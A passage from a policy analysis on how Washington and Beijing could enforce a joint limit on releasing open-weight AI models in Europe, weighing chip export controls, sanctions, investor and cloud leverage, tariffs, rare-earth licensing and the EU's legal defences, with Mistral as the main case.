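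Washington could deal with rented chips through a rule like its control on data centres. Under that control, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, calculated by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles and adding up the results. At the speed assumed earlier for Mistral's chips, each would score about 36,000, so roughly 330 chips, less than a tenth of Mistral's cluster, would reach the threshold. The control also applies if the owner changes how it uses the chips after buying them. If BIS wrote a similar rule about companies that publish covered models, a European data centre would risk its own supplies by renting chips to one.

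A Chinese developer that moved to Europe would already face these restrictions if it kept a Chinese parent. Quartz (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in May confirming that the licence requirement for buying chips also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A team that cut its corporate ties with China would find it easier to buy chips.

Selling chips with conditions would cause less of a dispute than refusing to sell them. In January 2026 BIS began to look more favourably on applications to sell H200 chips to China that met certain requirements, such as testing of the chips by an independent American laboratory before export, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). For sales to Europe, BIS would first have to require a licence, and could then grant one to any developer that agreed to follow the release limit.

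Washington could also restrict publication of the model itself. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the Diffusion Rule extended American controls to some closed weights trained abroad because they were trained on chips made with American technology. A new rule could drop that rule's exemption for open weights and require an American licence to publish a covered model trained in France on Nvidia chips. Unlike a refusal to sell chips, it would apply to models trained on chips that Europeans already owned. A developer with nothing to fear from Washington could ignore the rule, so enforcement would still depend mainly on other threats, including the loss of future chips.

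### The bills in Congress

Congress is considering three chip bills as part of the annual defence bill, none of which would restrict how many chips Europeans can buy. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills on 3 December. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The Chip Security Act would affect European buyers most directly, because it would make American chips easier to track. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year after the act became law to require a security mechanism on covered chips exported to any foreign country. The mechanism could be an occasional inspection or a signal that reveals a chip's location. Rehman objects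 that owners who knew when an inspection was coming could move their chips beforehand.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has also started requiring specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for American audits, Faisal reports.

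Tracking would help Washington enforce a cut-off by showing whether chips sold to a German company had ended up in a blacklisted developer's data centre. It would not show what the chips were computing or switch them off. Of the other two bills, one concerns China's access to chips and the other its access to chipmaking machines, though the second has angered the Netherlands.

### Why the threat has to come early

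Suppose a developer has 3,800 chips, takes three months for each training run, and replaces its chips every two years. If it plans to increase its computing power 3.2-fold a year, as Mistral's plans imply, each new set of chips must be about ten times as powerful as the last. The effect of a cut-off depends on when in this two-year cycle it comes.

| Washington stops sales | Training runs possible before the replacement is due |
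|---|---|
| Just after the developer installs the chips | 8 |
| One year later | 4 |
| Three months before the replacement is due | 1 |
| Just after the replacement arrives | 8 more, each about ten times as large |

These are maximums, because a real developer also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. Even so, a cut-off just after a delivery would have little effect on training for up to two years. McGuire similarly expects "a lag of a few years" between stopping exports to China and feeling the effect.

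The old chips would keep working after the missed replacement. If 5 percent failed each year and the developer could not replace them, about 3,430 would be left after two years, and the same run would take 100 days instead of 90. The developer would be held back more in training larger models. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly 13 months on the old cluster, compared with about 38 days on the new one.

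Under the equation from Ho and colleagues, a developer that learned half of the world's new algorithms would advance at 62 percent of the frontier's pace if its compute grew at the rate Mistral plans, but at 27 percent if it added no compute. If it started six months of frontier progress below a fixed threshold, it would reach the threshold in 10 months with the added compute and 22 months without it. A chip cut-off could therefore delay a European covered model by a year, but a developer already close to the threshold might reach it before running short of chips.

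Once a model is published, withholding chips could only punish the developer and discourage the next release, so Washington would want to make the threat while the developer was still deciding whether to publish. The 23 days between Large 4's preview and its publication would have been long enough to make the threat, since the US government acted against Anthropic's models in three days.

The threat of a cut-off should deter a developer from publishing a model if the loss from a cut-off, multiplied by the chance that Washington would carry out the threat, is greater than the gain from publishing. Suppose publishing is worth €200 million to a company and losing access to chips would cost it €2 billion. The threat should work if the company thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that Washington would carry it out. A company about to close would lose almost nothing, so even a certain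 cut-off would not deter it.

Washington would also have to convince developers that they would get their chips if they complied. A company that expected to lose them anyway might as well publish its model. A wealthy developer or a government could also stockpile enough chips for a covered model before any dispute began, and regular threats would encourage them to do so.

### Where else Europe could get chips

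Switching to chips from AMD, Google or Amazon would not help Europe, since a US ban could cover them as easily as Nvidia's. Huawei is the main supplier outside American control, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Chinese developers would compete for that supply, and they already say they have too little computing power.

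Huawei's chips are also weaker. McGuire estimates that Nvidia's best chip is about five times as good as Huawei's and, based on Huawei's own plans, would be seventeen times as good in two years. Matching 3,800 of Nvidia's best chips would take about 19,000 Huawei chips today and about 65,000 in two years. It would also take more electricity and much work to adapt the training software.

Using Huawei's chips carries a legal risk too. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who used the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without permission might be breaking American export law, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. Newer Ascend chips could raise the same problem. The legal risk would deter a European company much more if it still bought from Nvidia than if Washington had already cut it off.

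A joint release limit could completely rule out Huawei as an alternative chip supplier for Europe. If Beijing had banned its own companies from publishing covered models, it would have little reason to equip a European company to do so. If each country instead held back models voluntarily, Beijing's position would be less clear, because Chinese officials could let Huawei sell to Europe to gain influence there and truthfully say they had not broken any agreement.

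Smuggling could plausibly supply enough chips for a European developer. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A cluster like Mistral's equals about 8,600 H100s, or 1.3 percent of the central estimate. A small, secretive group might manage to smuggle that many, but Mistral, whose data centres are well known, could hardly hide a new cluster from its investors, its auditors or Nvidia.

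European chip designs cannot yet replace American chips for training large models. Axelera in the Netherlands and VSORA in France have concentrated on chips for running models that are already trained. SiPearl's Rhea is a general-purpose processor for supercomputers. In 2025 the EU began a €240 million project called DARE to develop European processors, including one for AI, but a new design usually takes years to reach large-scale production.

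A chip designed in Europe might not escape American control either. Companies that need the most advanced manufacturing generally use TSMC in Taiwan, where the foreign direct product rule could apply. TSMC and its partners are building a factory in Dresden, but they planned it for older types of chip, mainly for cars and industry. To be independent of Washington, Europe would need its own designs and its own advanced factories that don't use American equipment.

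### Whether Washington would carry it out

Cutting off one developer would cost Nvidia very little. At an assumed $40,000 each, 3,800 chips are worth about $150 million. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in one quarter selling less advanced chips to China, and has told investors to expect no future revenue from there. Cutting off all of Europe would cost Nvidia far more. But chipmakers are producing almost as much as they can, so Nvidia could probably sell many of the chips elsewhere while the shortage lasted.

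Nvidia would still have reason to resist. Senator Jim Banks says that in 2025 it spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his earlier bill to restrict its sales. Nvidia benefits when foreign customers believe they can rely on American chips, and a dispute with Mistral would damage that confidence even if the lost order was small.

The greater harm would be to American foreign policy. In its announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026) said that the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that 35 countries have signed a declaration on AI under an American plan to build a supply chain that relies less on China. It also reports that the EU stressed digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it depends on, after the order against Anthropic's models. Losing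 chips would alarm Europeans more than losing two closed models for a few weeks, because it would limit their ability to build AI of their own.

Europe has reacted this way before. In the mid-1960s the US government refused to let France's atomic energy commission import powerful American computers, to avoid helping France build a hydrogen bomb. France launched a national computer programme, the Plan Calcul, in 1966 and tested a hydrogen bomb two years later. The programme never produced a lasting rival to IBM, which also shows how hard it is to replace American hardware.

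There seems to be no public case of Washington blocking a European AI developer from buying chips, but it has come close to restricting European buyers more generally. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave the easiest access to the United States and 18 allies, including ten EU countries. The other 17 EU countries and Switzerland were placed in a middle group, whose buyers could import about 1,700 H100s without a licence, according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The Swiss supercomputer used to train Apertus has more than six times as many chips of a similar kind. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took full effect.

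In March 2026 BIS considered a new system that would base licence terms on how much computing power a company wanted to buy. An analysis from Fudan University says BIS withdrew it before issuing it. The Commerce Department had already called the Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", so it would have to reverse itself publicly to bring back licensing for most of Europe, though not to single out one company.

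In August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. He did not name the EU, but its digital laws were an obvious target. No chip restrictions on Europe appear to have followed.

The November rule contains a more specific threat. Data centres anywhere, including Europe, that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Washington is using the supply of future chips to change how foreign companies use the chips they already have, and it would need to do the same to Mistral. If it enforces the deadline against a European operator, Mistral will have a much better idea of how seriously to take such a threat.

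### ASML as counter-leverage

The American chip industry depends on one European product. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's chips. Europe 2031 forecasts that a shortage of these machines will slow the growth of the world's AI computing power until 2031, so a halt in deliveries would hurt American AI companies as well as chipmakers.

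If Europe withheld ASML's machines, the effect would be delayed too, because TSMC would keep making Nvidia's chips with the machines it already has. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would have an effect sooner. Either measure would also reduce Europe's own supply of chips and harm Taiwan and South Korea, which would have no part in the dispute. The United States could retaliate against ASML directly, because the company makes an essential part of its EUV light sources in California.

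The Dutch government would have to decide, since it licenses ASML's exports. It might be reluctant to risk its largest technology company for the French developer Mistral, even though ASML is a part owner. The government's recent dealings with Washington suggest that it prefers persuasion.

The MATCH Act, the third of the bills in Congress, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also said that allies should agree on export restrictions together.

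China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch prime minister and trade minister promised to do everything they could to stop the U.S. bill affecting ASML, and the trade minister arranged to argue against it in Washington in the second week of December. Senator Ruben Gallego has said that Congress may have to leave the bill until 2027 because it is too broad. Even with so much of ASML's business at stake, the Dutch government does not appear to have threatened to withhold any machines from American companies or their suppliers.

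## Pressure through investment, cloud services, trade and sanctions

Withholding chips could take a year or more to slow a European developer. Washington has quicker ways to put pressure on Mistral, which has American shareholders, owes a large debt in dollars and distributes its models through American clouds and websites. Tariffs and Chinese limits on rare earths would instead put pressure on European governments. Full financial sanctions could cripple an established company but could not physically prevent it from posting a finished model.

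### Mistral's shareholders

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round. One co-leader was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up with about €5 billion so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). The table combines the investor list in Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* with the few stakes that are public.

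| Shareholder | Home | Known stake or role |
|---|---|---|
| The three founders | France | At least 8% each in September 2025 |
| ASML | Netherlands | 11% in September 2025, with a seat on the strategic committee |
| Venture capital funds, including Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed | Mainly United States | Less than 30% in total in May 2026 |
| Samsung | South Korea | Led the 2026 round |
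| Scaleup Europe Fund, Bpifrance, Luxembourg | EU public money | Not published |
| Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures, BlackRock funds | United States | Not published |

Bloomberg Law's *Mistral's Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025) reports the founders' stakes. École Polytechnique (2025), where two of the founders studied, reports that ASML paid €1.3 billion for its share and became the largest shareholder. Arthur Mensch gave the figure for venture funds when a French parliamentary inquiry asked him whether Americans could buy Mistral. In the same sworn evidence, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said the company would gladly have taken European funds if there had been any.

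These stakes have since shrunk. If the whole €3 billion bought new shares, they make up about 14 percent of the company, and every older stake is 14 percent smaller. ASML's 11 percent would now be 9.4 percent, plus whatever it bought in the latest round. The venture funds' older shares would come to less than 26 percent. The American total would stay below 40 percent even if Americans had bought the entire round, which they did not. However, Mensch's figure may leave out corporate investors such as Nvidia.

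An investor's share of the votes in Mistral may not match its stake. Mistral AI's *Legal notice* lists the company as a simplified joint-stock company, and French law lets such a company decide in its articles how many votes each share carries and which decisions need shareholders' approval. Investors in young companies often obtain a veto over selling the business, issuing shares or taking on large debts, but management normally decides whether to publish a model. A minority shareholder could therefore block a release only if its contract gave it an unusually broad veto, and no such contract is public.

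ASML can also make its views known through its finance chief, Roger Dassen, who sits on Mistral's strategic committee, according to Capital Brief. ASML would therefore probably hear about a controversial release beforehand. It has business in both the United States and China to protect, as does Samsung, which has chip factories in Texas and Xi'an.

Investors have more influence over what Mistral can afford next. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral was spending 1 billion on research and development in 2026, as much as the yearly revenue it hoped to reach by December. He also said that 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, Mistral's goal for the end of the decade, costs $50 billion over five years. The September round, worth about $3.5 billion, would cover 7 percent of that. Because Mistral needs so much more money, it has to keep future investors willing to fund it, whatever its present ones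 can veto.

The US government would find it hard to direct this influence. It has no general power to tell a private fund how to vote its shares in a French company. Its rules on outbound investment, which have restricted American money for Chinese AI developers since January 2025, do not cover France. If American funds sold their shares in protest, Mistral's valuation might fall, but the company would lose no cash, because the buyers would pay the sellers. An American company also could not easily buy Mistral to shut it down. The founders say they won't sell, and the French government can review and block a purchase that would take a non-European investor past 25 percent of the votes in a company working on AI.

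European public money could also replace some American money. Replacing the entire September round would take 60 percent of the Scaleup Europe Fund, which is meant to support many companies. The fund could rescue Mistral once, but it could not finance a gigawatt of data centres.

### Loans in dollars

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed about $830 million, its first debt, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). The money helps pay for 13,800 Nvidia chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. None of the seven lenders is American. The law firm Gide, which advised Mistral, lists them as BNP Paribas, Bpifrance, Crédit Agricole, HSBC's continental European arm, La Banque Postale, Natixis and Japan's MUFG.

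The loan's currency exposes Mistral to American pressure more than the banks' nationality does. Gide puts the dollar part at about $720 million and the euro part at €94 million, so almost seven-eighths of the debt is in dollars. Banks usually settle large dollar payments through accounts in New York, where American law applies. In 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking sanctions by moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and paid almost $9 billion. If Washington sanctioned Mistral, these banks would probably stop processing its payments within a day and refuse it new loans.

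Linklaters, which advised the banks, describes the loan as limited recourse, meaning the lenders rely mainly on the financed project for repayment and have little claim on the rest of the company. If Mistral defaulted, the banks might therefore take over the data centre but leave the rest of its business intact. But Mistral planned to train its own models in that data centre, which has more than three times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4.

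### Clouds and download sites

Fortune (2025) reported that deals with the American cloud companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM had made Mistral's products easier to get. Mensch told the inquiry that American cloud giants supply 80 percent of Europe's digital services. A European bank that runs Mistral's model in "its own cloud" may well be renting that cloud from Microsoft.

The US government could use sanctions, or whatever law put the release limit into effect, to order these companies to stop offering a covered model. The CLOUD Act, which worries many Europeans, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, but it does not let them order those companies to cut off a customer's service.

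A cloud company can comply with sanctions within hours. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy after the EU sanctioned it, then restored them about a week later when Nayara sued. If cloud companies cut off Mistral, it would lose sales and convenience, but it could keep running on its own equipment and publishing models. Gerut reports that Mistral was due to have 50 megawatts of its own computing capacity in the summer of 2026. Mensch mentioned a 25-megawatt site in Sweden and an 80-megawatt one planned in France for 2027.

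Washington would do itself a lot of harm for such a modest result. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official recruiting countries to an American-led AI supply chain, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios. If American cloud companies removed a French model on US government orders, many of the customers he hopes to persuade would conclude that they needed their own cloud services.

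The US government also has power over Hugging Face, which has three French founders and a large Paris office but is incorporated in Delaware. Hugging Face could take down a model in minutes, but that would still be too slow to keep a popular model from spreading. A version of Large 4 compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes up about 525 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit connection can download in 70 minutes. If every computer with a complete copy passes on one more in that time, the number of copies doubles every 70 minutes, and one copy becomes more than a thousand within 12 hours.

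Mistral has already released a model without relying on a website to host it. In September 2023, it published its first model by posting a link to a peer-to-peer download, in which users fetch pieces of the file from one another rather than from a central server. Meta's first Llama model spread the same way in March 2023, after someone leaked it. Meta had copies removed from Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but could not remove the rest.

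Removal from Hugging Face would still have some effect. Many companies download only from sources they trust, and a copy from an unknown server could contain altered weights. Mistral could solve that problem by publishing a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Casual users might still give up, but a skilled attacker would find a copy, so a release limit aimed at hackers would deter most of the harmless users and few of the people it was meant to stop. Under a joint limit, Beijing would presumably also make Alibaba's ModelScope, the main Chinese alternative, remove the models.

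### Sanctions on a company or its staff

Sanctions combine several of these threats. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat, and the Treasury can then add people and companies to its blocking list the same day. Americans may no longer deal with them, and their property in the United States is frozen. If Mistral were listed, it would lose its American investors, clouds, chip supplier and customers at once. Most European banks would also drop it rather than risk losing access to dollars.

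An existing US sanctions programme against foreign hackers also covers those who give them material support. In March 2024 the Treasury used it against Intellexa, a group of spyware companies with branches in Greece and Ireland. Intellexa sold to particular clients, so the programme would be harder to apply to a developer that publishes weights for anyone to use. A new presidential order written for covered models would give officials a stronger legal basis.

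The 1977 act does not allow the president to use it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too. However, the exemption excludes some items under export control, and even if it covered weights, it would not protect the developer's bank accounts or chip orders.

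The closest precedent for sanctions on something anyone can copy is Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it, and GitHub deleted the code and its developers' accounts. Within weeks an American professor had reposted the code, and the Treasury clarified that Americans could lawfully copy and discuss it. Use of the program fell sharply but never stopped, since it ran on thousands of computers that no single party controlled. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owned the self-running parts of the program, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Mistral would probably be easier to sanction effectively, because it is a company with owners, offices and debts.

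The United States has also used sanctions against individual Europeans. From February 2025 it imposed them on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague and then on a series of judges, over cases against Israelis and Americans. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told *Le Monde* that companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts, Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France, and some European banks had turned him away. The court continued its work despite the sanctions, and in December 2025 its appeals judges rejected an Israeli attempt to stop the Gaza investigation.

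That same month the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. The EU did not repeal its digital rules. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a new investigation of Elon Musk's platform X over its chatbot Grok.

Judges and officials may be harder to pressure than business people. The court's judges had sworn to decide cases independently and would have disgraced themselves by giving in, while a chief executive answers to investors and can defend giving in as prudent. Under Treasury rules, sanctions on Mistral's founders would automatically extend to the company only if sanctioned people together owned at least half of it, and the three founders held about a quarter in 2025. But banks and suppliers would hesitate to deal with a company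 whose chief executive was under sanctions.

### Tariffs

Tariffs would put pressure on European governments. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an extra duty of 10 percent would come to €53 billion a year if trade stayed the same, more than 50 times the yearly revenue Mistral expects. Hardly any of it would fall on Mistral, which exports no goods, but German carmakers and French winemakers would soon complain to their governments about having to pay for an AI release.

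Trump could threaten such tariffs overnight under the 1977 emergency act until February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling left sanctions under the act untouched. The other tariff powers are slower or narrower. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days, but only to deal with a balance-of-payments problem, which a published model is not. Section 301 of that act covers unreasonable foreign practices and fits a dispute over AI much better, but it requires an investigation that can take a year.

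The United States can also use Section 301 against a single company. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office, complaining about EU digital rules, named nine European companies that did business freely in the United States, including Mistral and much larger companies such as SAP and Siemens. It warned that American law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services. No restriction on Mistral seems to have followed. Mistral would have survived one, since Mensch told the inquiry that about 75 percent of its revenue came from Europe, and some of the rest came from Asia.

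American threats over digital rules have had mixed results. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU has kept its main digital laws despite repeated threats. But that summer it accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports without retaliating, and promised not to charge American platforms for using European networks. These cases suggest that governments give way when the concession would hurt them much less than the tariff. Blocking one company's model could look like such a concession.

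### Chinese pressure

China has little direct leverage over Mistral, which seems to have few customers there, but it has strong leverage over European industry. China supplies about 98 percent of the EU's rare-earth magnets, which are used in electric motors, wind turbines and weapons. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. By early June, European car-parts makers had shut some production lines, and their trade association said Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of licence applications.

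Licences suit this kind of pressure because an official can delay one without announcing a reason. The developer's government would feel the effect within weeks, and Beijing could deny any connection with AI. Beijing can also put a foreign company on its unreliable entity list, which bars the company from trade and investment in China. Listing Mistral would scarcely hurt it but would frighten its customers and shareholders, including Airbus, which assembles aircraft in Tianjin.

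The best evidence that Chinese pressure can change a European government's decision about one company is the case of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia's management. Days later China blocked exports of the company's chips from its Chinese factory, and carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, partly in return for a concession, since China had begun to allow exports again after talks with Washington. A Dutch court had separately suspended the company's chief executive, and that suspension remained in force.

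Pressure worked in less than two months on a government that had called the matter one of economic security. Lithuania held out longer in 2021, when China blocked its exports because it had let Taiwan open an office under Taiwan's own name. But Lithuania sold very little to China, and the United States supported it. If the United States and China agreed to limit releases, a European government could not count on either one for support against the other, because both would be asking for the same thing.

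### Europe's legal defences

The EU adopted its Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023, largely because of what had happened to Lithuania. The instrument applies when another country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The Commission has about four months to investigate, and the Council then has eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion exists. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts.

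The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. No single government has a veto, as each does over EU sanctions. But Germany, Italy and Poland together have about 40 percent of the population, so they could block a decision if any fourth country joined them in voting against it or abstaining.

The definition leaves a gap that matters for open-weight models. The instrument would clearly apply if Washington threatened tariffs unless France banned a release, because Washington would be trying to obtain an act by a member state. It might not apply if Washington threatened Mistral with sanctions unless the company held back its own model, because no government would have to do anything. The Commission could still argue that the real target was a European decision to leave publication free, but lawyers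 for cautious governments would have an easy objection. A company under sanctions also might not survive six months of investigation and voting.

The EU's blocking statute of 1996 is meant to protect companies. It forbids Europeans to obey the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars courts in the EU from enforcing those laws, and lets companies sue for losses the laws cause. The Commission can add a law to the annex unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. It added the American sanctions on Iran in 2018, after Trump restored them. Total, Siemens, Maersk and other large companies left Iran anyway, because they feared losing the American market much more than a European fine. The EU does not appear to have listed the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court, although Guillou, one of the court's judges, asked it to.

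A bank that wanted to drop Mistral could probably do so even if the EU's blocking statute applied. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case between Bank Melli Iran and a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. If the evidence suggests that the company was obeying listed sanctions, it has to prove otherwise, and a court must weigh the losses it would suffer by continuing the contract. Even if Mistral won such a case, the ruling might come years after it needed the account.

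Europe's market is a better defence than either law. The EU buys well over €100 billion more in services from the United States each year than it sells there, much of it from the technology companies whose support Trump values. Mensch told the inquiry that a Europe that imported all its digital services would have no means of influencing the United States. Europe's dependence on American cloud services also weakens its threat to tax them, however, because it would need years to replace them.

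### The Greenland threat of January 2026

On 17 January 2026 Trump said he would impose an extra 10 percent tariff on goods from eight European countries from 1 February, rising to 25 percent in June, until Denmark agreed to sell Greenland. All eight had sent small numbers of troops to the island. Emmanuel Macron called for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. The EU prepared to let €93 billion of suspended retaliatory tariffs take effect, and the European Parliament stopped work on approving the previous summer's trade deal. On 21 January, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, Trump withdrew the threat and announced a framework for talks on Arctic security, although Denmark had not given up any territory.

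The threat failed in its stated aim, but it is unclear whether European firmness was the reason. American shares had fallen by about 2 percent the day before, and some Republicans in Congress objected to threatening a NATO ally. The EU never activated the instrument, so the episode did not test whether enough governments would vote for it.

The Greenland dispute is also a poor guide to a dispute over model weights. Giving up Greenland was unthinkable for Denmark, and every other European government could imagine being next. Few voters would feel as strongly about a Mistral model, and many might agree that it was dangerous. Washington would also be defending a security agreement with China rather than claiming an ally's land. However, Trump made his Greenland threat under tariff powers that the Supreme Court took away a month later.

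### Which means could stop a release

| Means | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Stop it only with a contractual veto, or if the company soon needs money | Can refuse to finance the next model |
| Clouds and download sites | Cannot stop it | Reduce sales and casual use |
| Sanctions on the company | A credible threat would probably deter Mistral | Could bankrupt it |
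| Sanctions or visa bans on staff | Depends on the person | Cause personal hardship |
| Tariffs and rare-earth licences | Stop it only if a government then orders the company to wait | Harm other industries |

A threat of US sanctions would put the most pressure on Mistral, which has dollar debts, foreign investors and years of construction to finance. It would put much less on a bankrupt start-up, or on a Swiss university consortium whose staff could publish the model weights and return to teaching. The US government would also have to justify imposing the kind of sanctions it uses against Russian oligarchs on a company part-owned by EU public funds.

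Trade pressure can work only if a government can act in time. If a model had a preview as long as Large 4's, a national export order could in principle come quickly enough to stop its release. Under current American law, new tariffs might take months, but China could begin delaying licences at once. A joint limit would therefore give Washington a quick way to put pressure on European governments, which it lacks on its own.

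## Whether European governments would join, tolerate or defy the limit

Pressure on European governments would stop a release only if they were willing to act against a European developer. None appears to have said publicly what it would do about a US–China release limit. Judging by their conduct on related questions, they might join a limit they had helped to write, especially if they got access to the withheld models in return. They would be more likely to resist one that the United States and China presented as final.

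A government that joined would hold its own developers to the release threshold. One that defied the limit would openly support publication with money, public computing power or diplomatic protection. A government that tolerated the limit would raise no objection but let developers decide whether to follow it. This is the easiest course because it requires no new law and no dispute. But if Mistral wanted to publish a model covered by the limit, a tolerant government would let it, and the US government would see little difference between that and defiance.

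### Support for open source and support for covered models

The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order against Anthropic's models. The package contains an Open Source Strategy and proposed laws on chips, cloud computing and AI. In *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the Commission complains of "unjustified or wide-ranging export controls" and puts the EU's yearly spending on mostly American proprietary IT at €264 billion. It presents open source as one way to reduce this dependence.

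Very little of the strategy concerns AI models. It defines open source as software whose licence meets the standard of the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit. That standard forbids discrimination against any group or field of use. Mistral Large 4 would not meet it because its licence excludes hosting companies. The Commission nevertheless praises Mistral's open-weight models as a "sovereign alternative" to closed ones. It also promises to support open source AI models "taking into account the appropriate safeguards", but does not define those safeguards. An official could cite that phrase either for or against releasing a covered model.

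The planned funding is also modest. The Commission estimates that the whole strategy, which also covers operating systems, email and much else, needs €2 billion of public and private money over seven years. That is about €290 million a year, little more than a third of the $900 million that a single Mistral training run might cost three years from now.

The planned AI gigafactories would help more. Each must have computing power equal to at least 75,000 advanced chips, enough for about 4.5×10^26 FLOP in 90 days under the assumptions used earlier. But the Commission expects companies to use them for proprietary models as well, so models trained there would not necessarily have open weights. Governments could even require gigafactory users to respect a release threshold. The Centre for Future Generations wants to give applicants with open-source plans preference for public computing power,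 but it also wants openness to depend on demonstrated safety.

The G7's digital ministers, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Britain, made a similar distinction in a non-binding statement on AI openness on 29 May. They said that openness benefits research and growth, but that governments should also consider dual-use concerns and security vulnerabilities (G7 (2026)). Any of these governments could therefore restrict a dangerous model and still say that it supports open source.

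### Objections to the American order

European leaders objected to the June order mainly because it shut Europe out. Two days after the order, the Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that she asked both for cooperation on powerful models and for quick action to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

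At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He wanted the democracies' security agencies to work together and to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. In case that failed, he promised more money for French AI. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* adds that Macron asked for wider access to Anthropic's Mythos so that Europeans could protect their critical infrastructure.

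The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also hoped for close coordination with Washington, because the technology's potential "should be available for all countries". The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes a possible compromise that would give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. The leaders discussed the idea but left the details open, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The G7 Research Group, at the University of Toronto, mentions reports that the scheme would become a US-led coalition on AI.

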